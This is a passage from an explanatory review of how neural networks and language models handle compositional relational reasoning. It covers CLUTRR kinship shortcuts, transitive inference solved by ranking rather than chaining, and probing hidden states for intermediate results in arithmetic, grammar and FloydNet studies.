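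The coarse encoding for this task discarded the order of the moves and treated moves that differ by half a turn as the same. With this encoding, the three models scored between 6.1% and 7.7%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. So a coarse summary isn't a good way to represent sequences in general, and its advantage on CLUTRR depends on the structure of families.

The control can't show that losing the order caused the failure, though, because the coarse encoding also loses information about the moves themselves, and the models that received every move in its position scored just as badly, at 6.2% to 6.4%.

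On GraphLog, a collection of 57 artificial worlds with different rules for combining relations, the more useful cue also depended on the model. Logistic regression again did better with counts (30%) than with positions (23%), while CatBoost did better with positions (28%) than with counts (13%). Testing a single weak baseline can therefore make a shortcut look useless when a different model could exploit it.

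### Flaws in the family stories

A long CLUTRR chain takes less reasoning to solve than its number of links suggests. Every answer lies within two generations of the starting person, so in a ten-link chain most of the moves up and down must cancel out, or many links must go sideways to siblings and spouses. Some sideways links, like the two "brother" links at the end of Juan's story, change almost nothing, so a solver can skip them and take the gender from the last word. A ten-link chain with many such links may need only two or three compositions that change the relation.

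Some questions also have no single right answer. Under one of CLUTRR's rules, the grandfather of a person's child is that person's father, though he could equally be the father-in-law. Another rule makes a child's uncle the person's brother, although he might be a spouse's brother, and a third counts a spouse's child as the person's own, which leaves out stepchildren. Sinha and colleagues chose the rules so that each combination would have one result, and a network trained on CLUTRR can learn these conventions. A language model without that training might reasonably answer "father-in-law" and be marked wrong. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, note that ambiguities or errors give some relational datasets several possible answers, and allow a method to return more than one.

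Another problem is that some chains can be solved only in a particular order. Suppose the links are father, brother, daughter and uncle. From left to right, the father's brother is an uncle and the uncle's daughter is a cousin, but CLUTRR has no "cousin" relation and no rule for continuing from one. The chain can be solved from the other end, because the daughter's uncle is her father's brother. That makes him a brother of the first two men in the chain, so the answer is "uncle".

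Khalid and Schockaert point out that a graph network usually has to compose relations from one end of a chain, which can produce intermediate relations that never appeared in training. They gave EpiGNN a second pass that starts from the other end, and without it, accuracy on ten-link chains dropped from 99% to 82%. A network can therefore have a working composition step and still fail on an intermediate relation it never learned to represent.

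### Matching pieces of earlier problems

Shortcuts based on cues like generation and gender use little of a problem's structure. A more sophisticated shortcut would reuse large pieces of problems from training. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues proposed that transformers often solve multi-step problems this way, an idea known as the *subgraph-matching hypothesis*.

Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a *computation graph*, which has a node for every input and sub-result, and arrows from each value to the values computed from it. In the step-by-step solution for Juan, arrows run from "wife" and "son" to the sub-result "son", and from that sub-result and the next "son" to "grandson". The full computation of a sub-result is its node together with everything that feeds into it. They counted how often the full computations needed for each test problem had appeared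 in training, and compared these counts between problems the model got right and those it got wrong.

The tasks were multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem, in which a solver builds the best answer from the best answers to smaller parts. Versions of GPT-3 trained further on these tasks did very well on the problem sizes they had trained on and badly on larger ones. For multiplication and dynamic programming, the problems the models solved correctly shared more of their computations with the training data than the problems they got wrong.

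This correlation is weaker evidence for matching than it looks. The smallest matched piece is a single composition, such as "son" and "son" making "grandson", and a network that composes would also be more reliable on pairs it had seen often. Common pieces may also be easier for other reasons. To tell the two explanations apart, a test needs problems where every pair is familiar but the longer pieces are not, which should defeat only a network that matches large pieces. The table models improved suddenly on four-link chains but hardly at all on five-link chains, which looks much more like matching, though these models are far simpler than a transformer.

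The 2023 language models are several generations old, and newer models can write long chains of reasoning before answering. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an early model of this type, on family trees and general graphs. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than models without such reasoning, and was limited mainly by the number of tokens, or word-pieces, it could use.

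*PBEBench* (2025) found a smaller gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models on CLUTRR than on its own multi-step problems. On CLUTRR, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models did best at medium reasoning effort. They did worse at the highest setting, mostly because they more often failed to finish their reasoning and gave no answer.

These results count against any claim that language models inherently can't handle deep problems, but they don't refute subgraph matching. Written steps divide a deep problem into many shallow ones, and a model could solve each by recalling a familiar piece. If it recalls single pairs and feeds each result into the next step, it is carrying out the step-by-step algorithm in its written steps, whatever happens inside a single pass through its layers.

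### When one path isn't enough

Every CLUTRR rule composes two relations into one, so a single path between two people is enough to answer the question. Khalid and Schockaert designed two tests, one about regions in space and one about intervals in time, where a single path is often not enough.

Suppose a vineyard lies inside a park, and the park partly overlaps a flood zone. The vineyard could be separate from the flood zone, touching its edge, partly overlapping it or completely inside it. Now suppose the vineyard also contains a pond that partly overlaps the flood zone. This second path alone implies that the vineyard either partly overlaps the flood zone or contains all of it. Only partial overlap is compatible with both paths. A solver therefore has to keep a set of possibilities for each path and find what the sets have in common, because following the best single path isn't enough.

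Khalid and Schockaert trained models on problems with one to three paths of two to four links and tested them on paths of up to nine links. EpiGNN, which tracks a probability for each possible relation and combines evidence from different paths, averaged 96% on the spatial test. It scored 80% on the hardest setting, three paths of nine links. Edge transformers also did well on most spatial problems but fell behind on the hardest ones.

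The rule learners that had nearly perfect scores on CLUTRR were largely ineffective because they cannot represent "one of these relations". On paths of five or more links, however, Khalid and Schockaert scored R5 and another rule-based system as zero because the systems took more than 30 minutes to answer.

Das and colleagues went further with NoRA, a test in which the answer may depend on someone who isn't on any path between the two items in the question. In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve, and the question is how Mary is related to Rome. John's home shows where his mother lives only if he is a minor, and the only evidence for that is his schoolmate Eve, who isn't on the path from Mary to John to Rome. Under the test's rules, people with schoolmates are underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome.

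NoRA also includes uncertain facts. In the same story, Mary's colleague Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. Colleagues live in the same place and nobody lives in two places, so Bob must live in Rome. Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul, but the story doesn't give enough information to tell which, so the correct answer to a question about Eve and Ann is that no relation follows. The solver has to infer all of these rules from examples.

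Das and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of inference steps, the number of separate derivations the uncertain facts require, and how far the reasoning departs from a single path. Leading neural models for relational reasoning performed poorly on the new test. Their success on CLUTRR depended on a form of composition that works for chains but doesn't extend to these problems.

### A checklist for a held-out test

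- Withhold combinations but not the basic pairs. Every pair of relations that a test chain needs should occur in training, or a failure may only mean that the network never learned a rule. Leave out some combinations at the training lengths as well as all longer chains, and put some familiar pairs in positions where training never had them.
- Test several lengths beyond the longest training chain and report each one separately. An average can hide a network that succeeds on the next length and fails on the rest.
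- Vary the wording separately from the relations. A run with the same wording in training and testing shows how many errors come from reading the prose.
- Run baselines that see only the most common answer, the relation counts, the adjacent pairs, the first few links or the last link. Try more than one kind of model on each. Include a model that is known to do better from the same examples, so that a low score can't simply mean that the training data were inadequate.
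- Balance the answers at every length, and within each combination of generation and gender. Add pairs of chains with the same links in a different order and different answers, such as "father's sister" and "sister's father".
- Check that each story has only one answer by looking for other families that fit it. If there are several, accept them all or remove the question.
- For a language model, state whether it could write out its reasoning and how often it ran out of space. Generate new stories, because CLUTRR has been public since 2019 and its examples may be in the training data.
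- Treat a pass as evidence against the particular shortcuts in the baselines. It doesn't reveal whether the network worked along the chain or combined neighbouring pairs, and an untested cue could still explain the score.
- Before concluding from a failure that a network can't compose, rule out trouble with the prose, small errors that add up over many steps, an unfamiliar intermediate relation and an answer key that rejects valid readings.

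## Transitive inference can be solved by ranking instead of chaining

Transitive inference means working out that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Psychologists have tested it for decades in children and in animals, including monkeys and pigeons. A network can judge every unseen pair correctly by ranking the items, without composing any relations, even though the task seems to be about the simplest possible case of composing them.

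In the usual version, the network trains only on neighbours from an ordered list. With seven items, A to G, it trains on six pairs (A over B, B over C, and so on down to F over G) and must then judge the other fifteen. Nine of those include A or G and are too easy, because A always wins in training and G always loses. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that the psychologists Peter Bryant and Thomas Trabasso used lists of five items partly to avoid testing the ends. With seven items, six unseen pairs leave out both ends, such as B against E. Win rates don't help with these, because every inner item wins half of its training comparisons.

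### Two ways to compare B with E

A chaining solver combines "B over C" and "C over D" to derive the sub-result "B over D", then combines that with "D over E" to get "B over E".

A solver that ranks gives each item one score and compares the scores:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

B leads E by 2 − (−1) = 3, so B wins. The solver doesn't compare B with C or D to get this answer. It still gets all 21 pairs right because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

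A model can learn these scores from neighbouring pairs alone. Suppose every score starts at zero, and each pass through the six pairs adjusts the scores so that each winner comes closer to leading its neighbour by 1. On the first pass only A and G move, because each inner item's win raises its score exactly as much as its loss lowers it. After that pass, A already leads B by part of the required gap, so on the second pass B's loss to A lowers its score less than its win over C raises it, and B rises. F falls for the same reason, and C and E start to move on the third pass. Information travels along the chain during training, and at test time the model only has to subtract one score from another.

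### Why distance has opposite effects

The *symbolic distance* between two items is the difference in their ranks, so neighbours are at distance 1, and B and E are at distance 3. Chaining should get harder as distance grows, because each extra link adds a chance of error. If a solver uses each link correctly with probability *p*, and guesses whenever a link fails, its accuracy at distance *d* is (1 + *p<sup>d</sup>*)/2.

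Ranking should get easier as the items get further apart. If each score carries some random error, neighbours will sometimes swap places, but B and F rarely will. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and neighbouring scores one unit apart, the accuracy for items *d* places apart is Φ(*d*/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses *p* = 0.92 and σ = 1.

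| Pair | Distance | Chaining | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | 96% | 76% |
| B and D | 2 | 92% | 92% |
| B and E | 3 | 89% | 98% |
| B and F | 4 | 86% | over 99% |

People and animals usually do better when the two items in a pair are farther apart in the list, which is called the *symbolic distance effect*. This effect is evidence for ranking, but the end items can exaggerate it. Every pair at distance 5 or 6 in a seven-item list includes A or G, so a solver that knows only that A wins and G loses will also do better on those pairs.

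### Why ordinary learning produces a ranking

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, analysed how learning systems could come to generalise this way. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, restate the theory and extend it. It describes a network whose hidden features stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. For items *j* and *k*, the output splits into two parts:

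f(*j*, *k*) = *r<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>k</sub>* + *t<sub>jk</sub>*

A positive output means that *j* wins. The *r* terms are scores for single items, and *t<sub>jk</sub>* is a memory for that particular pair.

In an *additive* representation, each hidden feature responds to only one of the two items, so the network cannot memorize specific pairs. It can fit the adjacent pairs it is trained on only by giving the items descending scores, and those scores also determine its answer for every other pair.

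Most networks mix the two kinds of feature. The theory measures the mixture with a *conjunctivity factor*:

α = 1 − 2(κ<sub>o</sub> − κ<sub>d</sub>)/(κ<sub>s</sub> − κ<sub>d</sub>)

Each κ is the similarity between the hidden features for two inputs: κ<sub>s</sub> when the inputs are the same pair, κ<sub>o</sub> when they share one item in the same position, and κ<sub>d</sub> when they share none. If sharing one item gives half the similarity of sharing both, α is 0 and the representation is additive. If sharing one item makes no difference, α is 1 and the network is a lookup table. A standard network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15.

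Such a network could memorise all six training pairs and leave every score at zero. What prevents this is *norm minimisation*, the tendency of many training methods to find the smallest weights that fit the data. In this model the cost of a solution is

C = 2/(1 − α) · ‖*r*‖² + (1/α) · ‖*t*‖²

where ‖*r*‖² and ‖*t*‖² are the sums of the squared scores and squared pair memories. At α = 0.15, a unit of squared pair memory costs nearly three times as much as a unit of squared score. Because the costs are squared, it is also cheaper to share the work between scores and memories than to put all of it on one of them. The network therefore always learns some ranking. On an unseen pair the memory term is zero, so the ranking alone decides. Cheng and Lippl report that these models make no systematic errors on the standard task as long as α is below 1.

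The guarantee depends on the features staying fixed. Training that also changes the hidden layers can change α, and if it builds a separate feature for each training pair, the network becomes more like the lookup table and has no basis for ordering a new pair. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) argues that penalising large weights must arrange the items along a line in rank order, but its proof assumes that the network computes each comparison from a linear function of the item representations, which largely rules out memorising pairs.

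### Errors that chaining wouldn't make

A ranking can't represent a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Cheng and Lippl tested their theory with such a cycle. In their nine-item list, A to I, the one exception to the order is that F beats D, even though D beats E and E beats F. A network has to memorise at least part of this loop. The theory predicts that the loop also distorts the scores of nearby items, lowering C's and raising G's, sometimes so much that the network ranks G above C.

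They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen language models on lists like this, presented for example as results between invented sports teams. When the list had no exception, the models generalised well to unseen pairs. When it had one, they were mostly above chance within the ordered stretches at either end, but comparisons across the loop were erratic, and some were wrong more often than right. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the output layer of one Qwen model, a strong enough penalty on weight changes made it systematically wrong about C and G, as predicted. Chaining can't easily explain this error, because the training facts form a chain from C down to G but none from G up to C. However, training only the output layer matches the theory's assumption of fixed features unusually closely.

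### Recurrent networks that subtract

Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, trained recurrent networks whose hidden layers could change. Each network received one item, held it through a delay, received another, and had to indicate which ranked higher. They trained 200 networks in each of ten settings, and all 2,000 got every training pair right.

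The number of networks that also got every unseen pair right depended on the setting. With the strongest penalties on large weights and high activity, all of them did. With no penalties and the strongest initial connections, 162 of 200 did if training could adjust the input weights, and 65 of 200 did if it couldn't. So a network can learn the training pairs without learning a general solution. This fits the idea that keeping weights small favours a general solution, although the settings changed the initial weights as well as the penalties.

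Under strong penalties, the networks with trainable input weights compared the two items by subtraction. Each item moved the hidden state along a line by an amount that depended on its rank. During the delay, the state rotated by about half a turn, which reversed the sign of the first item's contribution. The second item then added its own contribution, which left the difference between the two.

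Networks with fixed input weights couldn't place the items on a line at the start, but many still generalised. Some of these also seemed to compare the items by a rotation. When Kay and colleagues added enough noise to cause errors, all the networks that generalised fully showed the distance effect, so the effect can't be used to identify the exact mechanism. People may not use simple subtraction either. In a test of 292 people, 65% responded faster when an end item came first, while the subtracting networks were usually faster when it came second.

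### Learning from the weights and from the prompt

A transformer can get the order of a set of items from its training or from its prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two lead to different solutions in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. They trained small transformers with two attention layers on seven images of handwritten characters, and during training asked only about characters next to each other in the order.

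When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network had to store it in its weights. It then did better than chance on unseen pairs at every distance, and better on distant pairs than on close ones. Geerts and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in the final hidden state, which accounted for about 41% of the total, arranged the pairs by signed distance, from G against A at one extreme to A against G at the other. We would expect this arrangement if the network gave each item a score and subtracted one score from the other.

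In the other condition, every training example had a new random order, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their results. The network answered questions about those pairs perfectly but was at chance on unseen pairs of inner items. Its largest direction of variation separated the two answers for neighbours but not for the unseen inner pairs.

The network had learned to match and copy. Attention heads in the first layer gave each position information about the previous one, and heads in the second layer found the queried pair in the prompt and copied its result. When Geerts and colleagues disabled all but two of the second-layer heads, accuracy depended on how strongly the remaining matching head attended to the correct entry. Adding the usual small networks between the attention layers made no difference. Training on non-neighbouring pairs as well produced transitive inference,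 though without a distance effect, so the network was capable of the task, but training on neighbouring pairs alone did not require it.

Geerts and colleagues got a different result when they first trained the network on linear regression. Each prompt gave examples of inputs and outputs related by a new linear rule, and the network had to apply that rule to another input. Without further training, this network could infer unseen pairs from a prompt and was more accurate on distant ones. It had no matching heads, and the direction with the most variation, now about 72% of the total, again ordered pairs by distance. A transformer can therefore build something like a ranking from a prompt. But a linear rule applied to two items side by side is already a sum of one contribution from each, so the pretraining supplied the additive form that the theory requires.

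Geerts and colleagues then gave language models lists of 20 items, told them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle, and required yes-or-no answers with no written reasoning. The number line gave better results in all seven models they describe except the smallest, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. The advantage was largest when the stated order contradicted real sizes, so that stored knowledge couldn't help. Some of the gap may exist because the circle misled the models, since order around a circle isn't transitive. Geerts and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts don't reveal what happened inside the models.

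### Ranking and chaining in the same model

Language models seem able to use both ranking and chaining. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, asked open models about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and invented ones, such as the heights of named people, whose neighbouring pairs were listed in the prompt. They never asked about the items at the ends. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between items for familiar orders and fell with it for invented ones. Forty people who learned one order of pictures and then received new orders showed the same reversal. Some earlier studies found that language models' accuracy rose with distance even for orders given in the prompt, so the reversal may depend on the model or the format.

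A drop in accuracy with distance isn't good evidence of chaining on its own. The match-and-copy network of Geerts and colleagues also does worse beyond distance 1, because it can answer only what the prompt states. The amount of written reasoning is more informative. In 18 of 19 models, invented orders required more of it than familiar ones, and the amount they required grew with distance.

Russin and colleagues also intervened inside one model, Qwen3-32B, using US states ordered by population. They erased the direction in its hidden states that encoded an item's rank. This made the model worse at recalling the familiar order but didn't impair its answers when it reasoned in writing from pairs listed in the prompt. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to those pairs during reasoning, impaired the answers after written reasoning but not recall. In this model,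 then, the two methods depend on largely separate components. The chaining happens in the written steps, so it isn't evidence that the model chains within a single pass.

### Which relations allow a ranking

Ranking the items is a correct, general solution that can let a network succeed on unseen pairs without chaining sub-results. It doesn't break down on longer chains, and it may even look better when the tested items are farther apart. But it needs a score for every item, so a network that has stored one order can't place a new item until it learns where that item belongs.

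One score per item is enough to represent a *total order*, in which any two different items are comparable and there are no cycles. Examples are "taller than" among people of different heights and "earlier than" among events at different times. Total orders are a small minority of possible relations. For seven items, there are 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2.1 million) ways to choose a winner in each pair, and only 5,040 of them are total orders.

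Kinship isn't a total order. Suppose Ann is Bob's mother and Carl is unrelated to both. To represent "ancestor of" with scores, Ann's score would have to be higher than Bob's, yet Carl's would have to equal both, which is impossible. Scoring people by generation narrows down the answer, as the cue-only baselines for family stories did, but it can't distinguish siblings from cousins because both have the same difference in score.

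More numbers per item can help. In a tree that records only one parent for each person, two numbers per person are enough to settle who descends from whom. They are the endpoints of an interval that contains the intervals of all that person's descendants. But for arbitrary graphs, the information stored for each item has to grow with the number of items. A network also has to work out its scores or intervals before it can compare them. Training can do this in advance for a fixed set of people, but family stories like CLUTRR's introduce a new family each time, so the network has to extract the family's structure from the story.

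## Probing hidden states for sub-results

To look for sub-results directly, instead of inferring them from test scores, researchers train a probe on the network's hidden states:

- They choose an algorithm that solves the task and write down the value it should hold after each word of the input.
- They run the trained network on many inputs and record its hidden states, without changing its weights.
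- They train a small model to predict those values from the hidden states, then test it on new inputs.
- They repeat this for a rival algorithm and compare how well the two sets of values can be predicted.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) developed this approach and called such a probe a *diagnostic classifier*. Their task was nested arithmetic, which can be solved exactly by two methods that produce different intermediate values.

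### Two ways to work through brackets

The expressions contained whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and a pair of brackets around every operation, as in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)).

The *recursive strategy* computes the value of each bracket before using it. When a bracket opens, the solver saves its current result and the pending operation on a *stack*, a store that returns the most recent item first, and starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, the solver retrieves both and applies the operation to the saved result and the bracket's value.

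The *cumulative strategy* keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. Subtracting a bracket reverses the signs inside it, so the example becomes 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. The solver still needs a stack to track which sign applies once a bracket closes, but the stack doesn't store any earlier results.

| After reading | Recursive: current bracket | Recursive: result on hold | Cumulative: total so far |
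|---|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | none | 5 |
| two | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| three | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| last closing bracket | −1 | none | −1 |

After "three", a network that uses the recursive strategy should hold −1, and one that uses the cumulative strategy should hold 6.

The cumulative strategy is compositional, because it computes each total from the previous total and the next signed number, much as the step-by-step method updates Kenneth's relation to each new person. But it isn't recursive over the brackets, because it never works out that (2 − 3) is −1 and so can't use that value in a larger calculation. It works without bracket values only because the language has no multiplication. In 1 + ((2 + 3) × 4), the running total would be 6 when the solver reached the 4, and the solver would need to know that 5 of the 6 came from inside the bracket to get the answer, 21.

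### Networks that follow the brackets by design

Hupkes and colleagues trained several kinds of network on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, using 3,000 of each length. They tested the networks on expressions with up to nine numbers, so lengths three, six, eight and nine were new.

One kind was a tree-shaped network, which receives the bracket structure along with the expression. It applies the same function at every bracket, starting from the innermost:

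p = tanh(W · [x<sub>1</sub>; x<sub>2</sub>; x<sub>3</sub>] + b)

Here x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are the hidden states for the two sides, x<sub>2</sub> is the state for the operator, and W and b are learned in training. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The task was to classify one expression as smaller than, equal to or larger than another. Six of the eight tree-shaped networks got between 98% and 99% of these comparisons right, and the other two did no better than chance.

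This design forces the network to work recursively, so Hupkes and colleagues didn't need a probe to find its strategy. The open question was how one function could work at every depth. Each hidden state had only two numbers, so they could plot the states as points. The states for single numbers lay in a different region from the states for whole brackets, but W moved both kinds onto one line when they were left-hand inputs and onto another, almost at right angles to the first, when they were right-hand inputs. The function could therefore take its own output as input, in principle any number of times.

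### What the recurrent network tracked

The other networks read the expressions one word at a time, with brackets as ordinary words, so they had to learn what a bracket does. An expression of nine numbers was 33 words long. Twenty of these networks were *gated recurrent networks*, which learn how much of their previous state to keep at each word. Most of the 20 generalised well to new lengths, although their errors increased gradually with length.

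Hupkes and colleagues probed the best of these networks, which had 15 hidden units. They used linear probes, which can only form a weighted sum of the units, so that the probes would read out information rather than perform complex computations themselves.

On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the correlation between the predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A probe also predicted whether the cumulative strategy should be adding or subtracting, with 98% to 100% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for expressions of nine.

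How well the probes fit depended on how the expression was bracketed. The probes for the cumulative strategy were very accurate when brackets nested to the left, as in (((5 − 2) − 3) − 7), but there the current bracket's value always equals the total so far, so a good fit doesn't favour either strategy. The strategies differ when brackets nest to the right. For (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))), the recursive strategy holds 5, 2, 3 and −4 after the four numbers, while the cumulative strategy holds 5, 3, 6 and −1. The probes for the cumulative strategy were inaccurate on expressions like this.

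Hupkes and colleagues also found this puzzling because the cumulative strategy should need less memory for right-leaning expressions, where all the brackets close at the end and no earlier sign has to be recovered. They noticed, too, that the probe's predicted total shifted a little at every word, while a true running total changes only when a number arrives. They concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, perhaps by absorbing each number more gradually. The results give good reason to doubt that this network kept a full stack of bracket values, but they leave its method partly unexplained.

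These networks were tiny by current standards, but researchers have since applied the same approach to transformers. In their 2025 study of shuffled objects, for example, Li, Guo and Andreas compared what probes could decode at each layer, which helped them distinguish step-by-step composition from composition in pairs.

### Partial results at the operators

Once an expression includes multiplication or division, a single running total is no longer enough to evaluate it. Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, looked for partial results in two transformers trained on a dataset of 112 million maths problems. The training data contained only the characters of each question and its answer. One network was a standard transformer, and the other had extra components meant to represent each symbol's role in the expression.

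Russin and colleagues wrote about 200 problems for each of six forms, such as (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub>. They compared pairs of problems of the same form instead of training a probe. If the vector at the first plus sign holds the sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, two problems with similar sums should have similar vectors there.

Across all the forms, the distance between two vectors at an operator correlated at about 0.31 with the difference between that operator's results. The correlation with the results of other operators in the same problems was only 0.12 in one network and 0.17 in the other. In the second network, the vector at the division sign seemed to follow the sum in the numerator in the first layer and the result of the division in later layers, which is the order composition requires.

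The correlation at a plus sign is weak evidence that the network added the two numbers. Vectors that only stored x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> side by side would also tend to be similar for problems with similar sums. If the two numbers were independent and normally distributed, storage alone would give a correlation of around 0.7. The change between layers at the division sign is harder to explain this way.

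The strength of these traces also did not predict accuracy well. The standard transformer solved 98.5% of problems of the form (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> × x<sub>3</sub>)/x<sub>4</sub>, although none of the three operators had a correlation above 0.30. It solved only 38% of problems of the form x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> × x<sub>3</sub>, where the correlations were about as strong or stronger. Both networks had done poorly in earlier tests on problems with larger numbers or more terms, so whatever partial results they computed did not give them a procedure that worked for problems of all sizes.

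### Grammar and the untrained baseline

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, probed for the parts of a much deeper structure. They used *context-free grammars*, sets of rules that replace one symbol with a short sequence of others until only letters remain. Their main grammars had seven levels and three letters, and produced strings of up to 729 letters. A *constituent* is the string of letters that comes from one symbol, and it contains smaller constituents.

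The same few letters could come from several symbols, so looking at nearby letters wasn't enough to recover the structure. The standard solution is dynamic programming, where each subproblem is to determine whether symbol *a* can produce the letters from position *i* + 1 to position *j*. If *b* can produce one stretch, *c* can produce the next, and a rule turns *a* into *b* followed by *c*, then *a* can produce both stretches together. This closely resembles composing neighbouring relations in a family chain.

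Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next letter, without showing them the constituents. They then trained linear probes to identify which constituent each letter belonged to at each level. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar for a GPT-2 variant that tracks relative positions, for DeBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing letters, and for an untrained GPT-2 with random weights.

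| Level of constituent | Trained GPT-2 variant | Trained DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Second | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| Third | 95% | 96% | 45% |
| Fourth | 93% | 84% | 59% |
| Largest | 94% | 78% | 69% |

Probing an untrained network is an important control because it shows how accurate a probe can be without any help from training. Random layers still carry a lot of information about the input, and some constituents are easy to guess because they are common. For another of the grammars, this baseline reached 93% on the largest constituents, only seven percentage points below the trained networks' 100%.

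DeBERTa's lower scores on large constituents suggest that the training task also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a network can usually fill in a missing letter from its close neighbours without working out the whole structure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried probes that could read only the hidden state at a constituent's last letter, or at that letter and the ones next to it. These were enough to identify the constituent in the GPT-2 networks. After subtracting the average effect of distance on attention, they also found that positions at the ends of constituents attended especially strongly to the nearest ends of other constituents. A network that stores results at those positions would need to attend to them to combine the results.

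Allen-Zhu and Li took this as evidence for something like dynamic programming. But the probes looked only for constituents in the correct structure, while a dynamic-programming algorithm may also compute many candidates that turn out to be wrong. There are also exponentially many ways to order the calculation, so they didn't claim to have identified a particular one. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) accepts that transformers approximately implement such an algorithm, but points out that the earlier work doesn't explain how training produces it or how much data it requires.

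### A layer-by-layer match in FloydNet

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, compared a network's layers with the successive steps of an algorithm. FloydNet keeps a hidden state for every ordered pair of items, rather like the table of relations between Kenneth, Stella and the others. To update the state for *i* and *k*, it considers every possible intermediate item *j* and forms a candidate from the two shorter relations:

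v<sub>ijk</sub> = W<sub>L</sub>R<sub>ij</sub> + W<sub>R</sub>R<sub>jk</sub>

R<sub>ij</sub> is the hidden state for *i* and *j*, and training sets the matrices W<sub>L</sub> and W<sub>R</sub>. The network takes an average of the candidates, weighted according to the current state for *i* and *k*. After *L* layers, these combinations can draw on up to 2<sup>*L*</sup> of the original pairs, because the maximum doubles with each layer, as it does when a solver combines neighbouring links.

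The Floyd–Warshall algorithm inspired FloydNet's design. This dynamic-programming method finds the shortest routes between all pairs of places by adding one intermediate place at a time and applying a fixed rule. FloydNet uses all the intermediate places at once and has to learn how to combine them.

Yu and colleagues also probed FloydNet's layers on a different task, which was to find the consecutive stretch of a list with the largest sum. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the answer is the last two numbers, which add up to 6. *Kadane's algorithm* solves this by moving along the list and updating the best stretch found so far. After each number in the example, that stretch is (3), (3), (4) and finally (4, 2). The predictions from successive layers followed a similar sequence of updates.

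Yu and colleagues describe the match as consistent with a learned procedure that updates a state, but say it doesn't by itself establish that the network faithfully executes Kadane's algorithm. They also present it as a single case study, on a task where the network was far from perfect. After training on lists of 16 numbers, FloydNet got at most 86% on lists of 64, compared with an average of 97% across 30 algorithmic tasks.

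The benchmark offers *hints*, the algorithm's intermediate states, as additional training targets. If a network was trained with hints, finding those states inside it isn't evidence that it discovered the algorithm from answers alone. FloydNet's accuracy with hints was higher on the list task (86%, compared with 81% without them) but lower on the Floyd–Warshall task (64%, compared with 96%), although the networks trained with hints had fewer layers.

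### When the probe does the work

A hidden state that preserves the whole input contains enough information to work out every sub-result. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the sub-results itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had computed them. Hupkes and colleagues recognised this risk when they considered probing the gates of their recurrent networks, which would need a more complex probe that might infer features the network never used.

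Restricting the probe to a weighted sum reduces the risk that it computes the sub-result itself, but how much this helps depends on the value being probed. Addition is a weighted sum, so if a recurrent network stored each number in a separate unit with the correct sign, a linear probe could add them up and appear to find a running total. This result would show that the network had computed the signs, but not that it had added the numbers.

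The same problem affects family chains. A person's generation is the sum of the moves up and down, so a linear probe could find it in a network that had stored the links without composing them. Decoding that Juan is two generations below Kenneth would therefore be weaker evidence of composition than decoding a relation that depends on the order of the links.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the *control task* in 2019 to check whether a probe can memorise its answers. For nested arithmetic, a researcher could assign an arbitrary number to each of the 882 possible two-number brackets, then train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learned these arbitrary values as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones would mean little. A linear probe with 15 inputs would surely fail to learn the arbitrary values, which is the desired result, but it could still add up numbers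 that the network had stored separately. The control can miss this because the probe would be calculating the answer, not memorising it.

A linear probe can't read some relations reliably unless the network has already combined the parts. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, gave GPT-2 simple facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and looked for whether the two colours matched. Let *a* and *b* stand for the two colours, each coded as −1 or +1. Their product *ab* is +1 if the colours match and −1 if they differ. The average hidden state for each combination of colours can be written as

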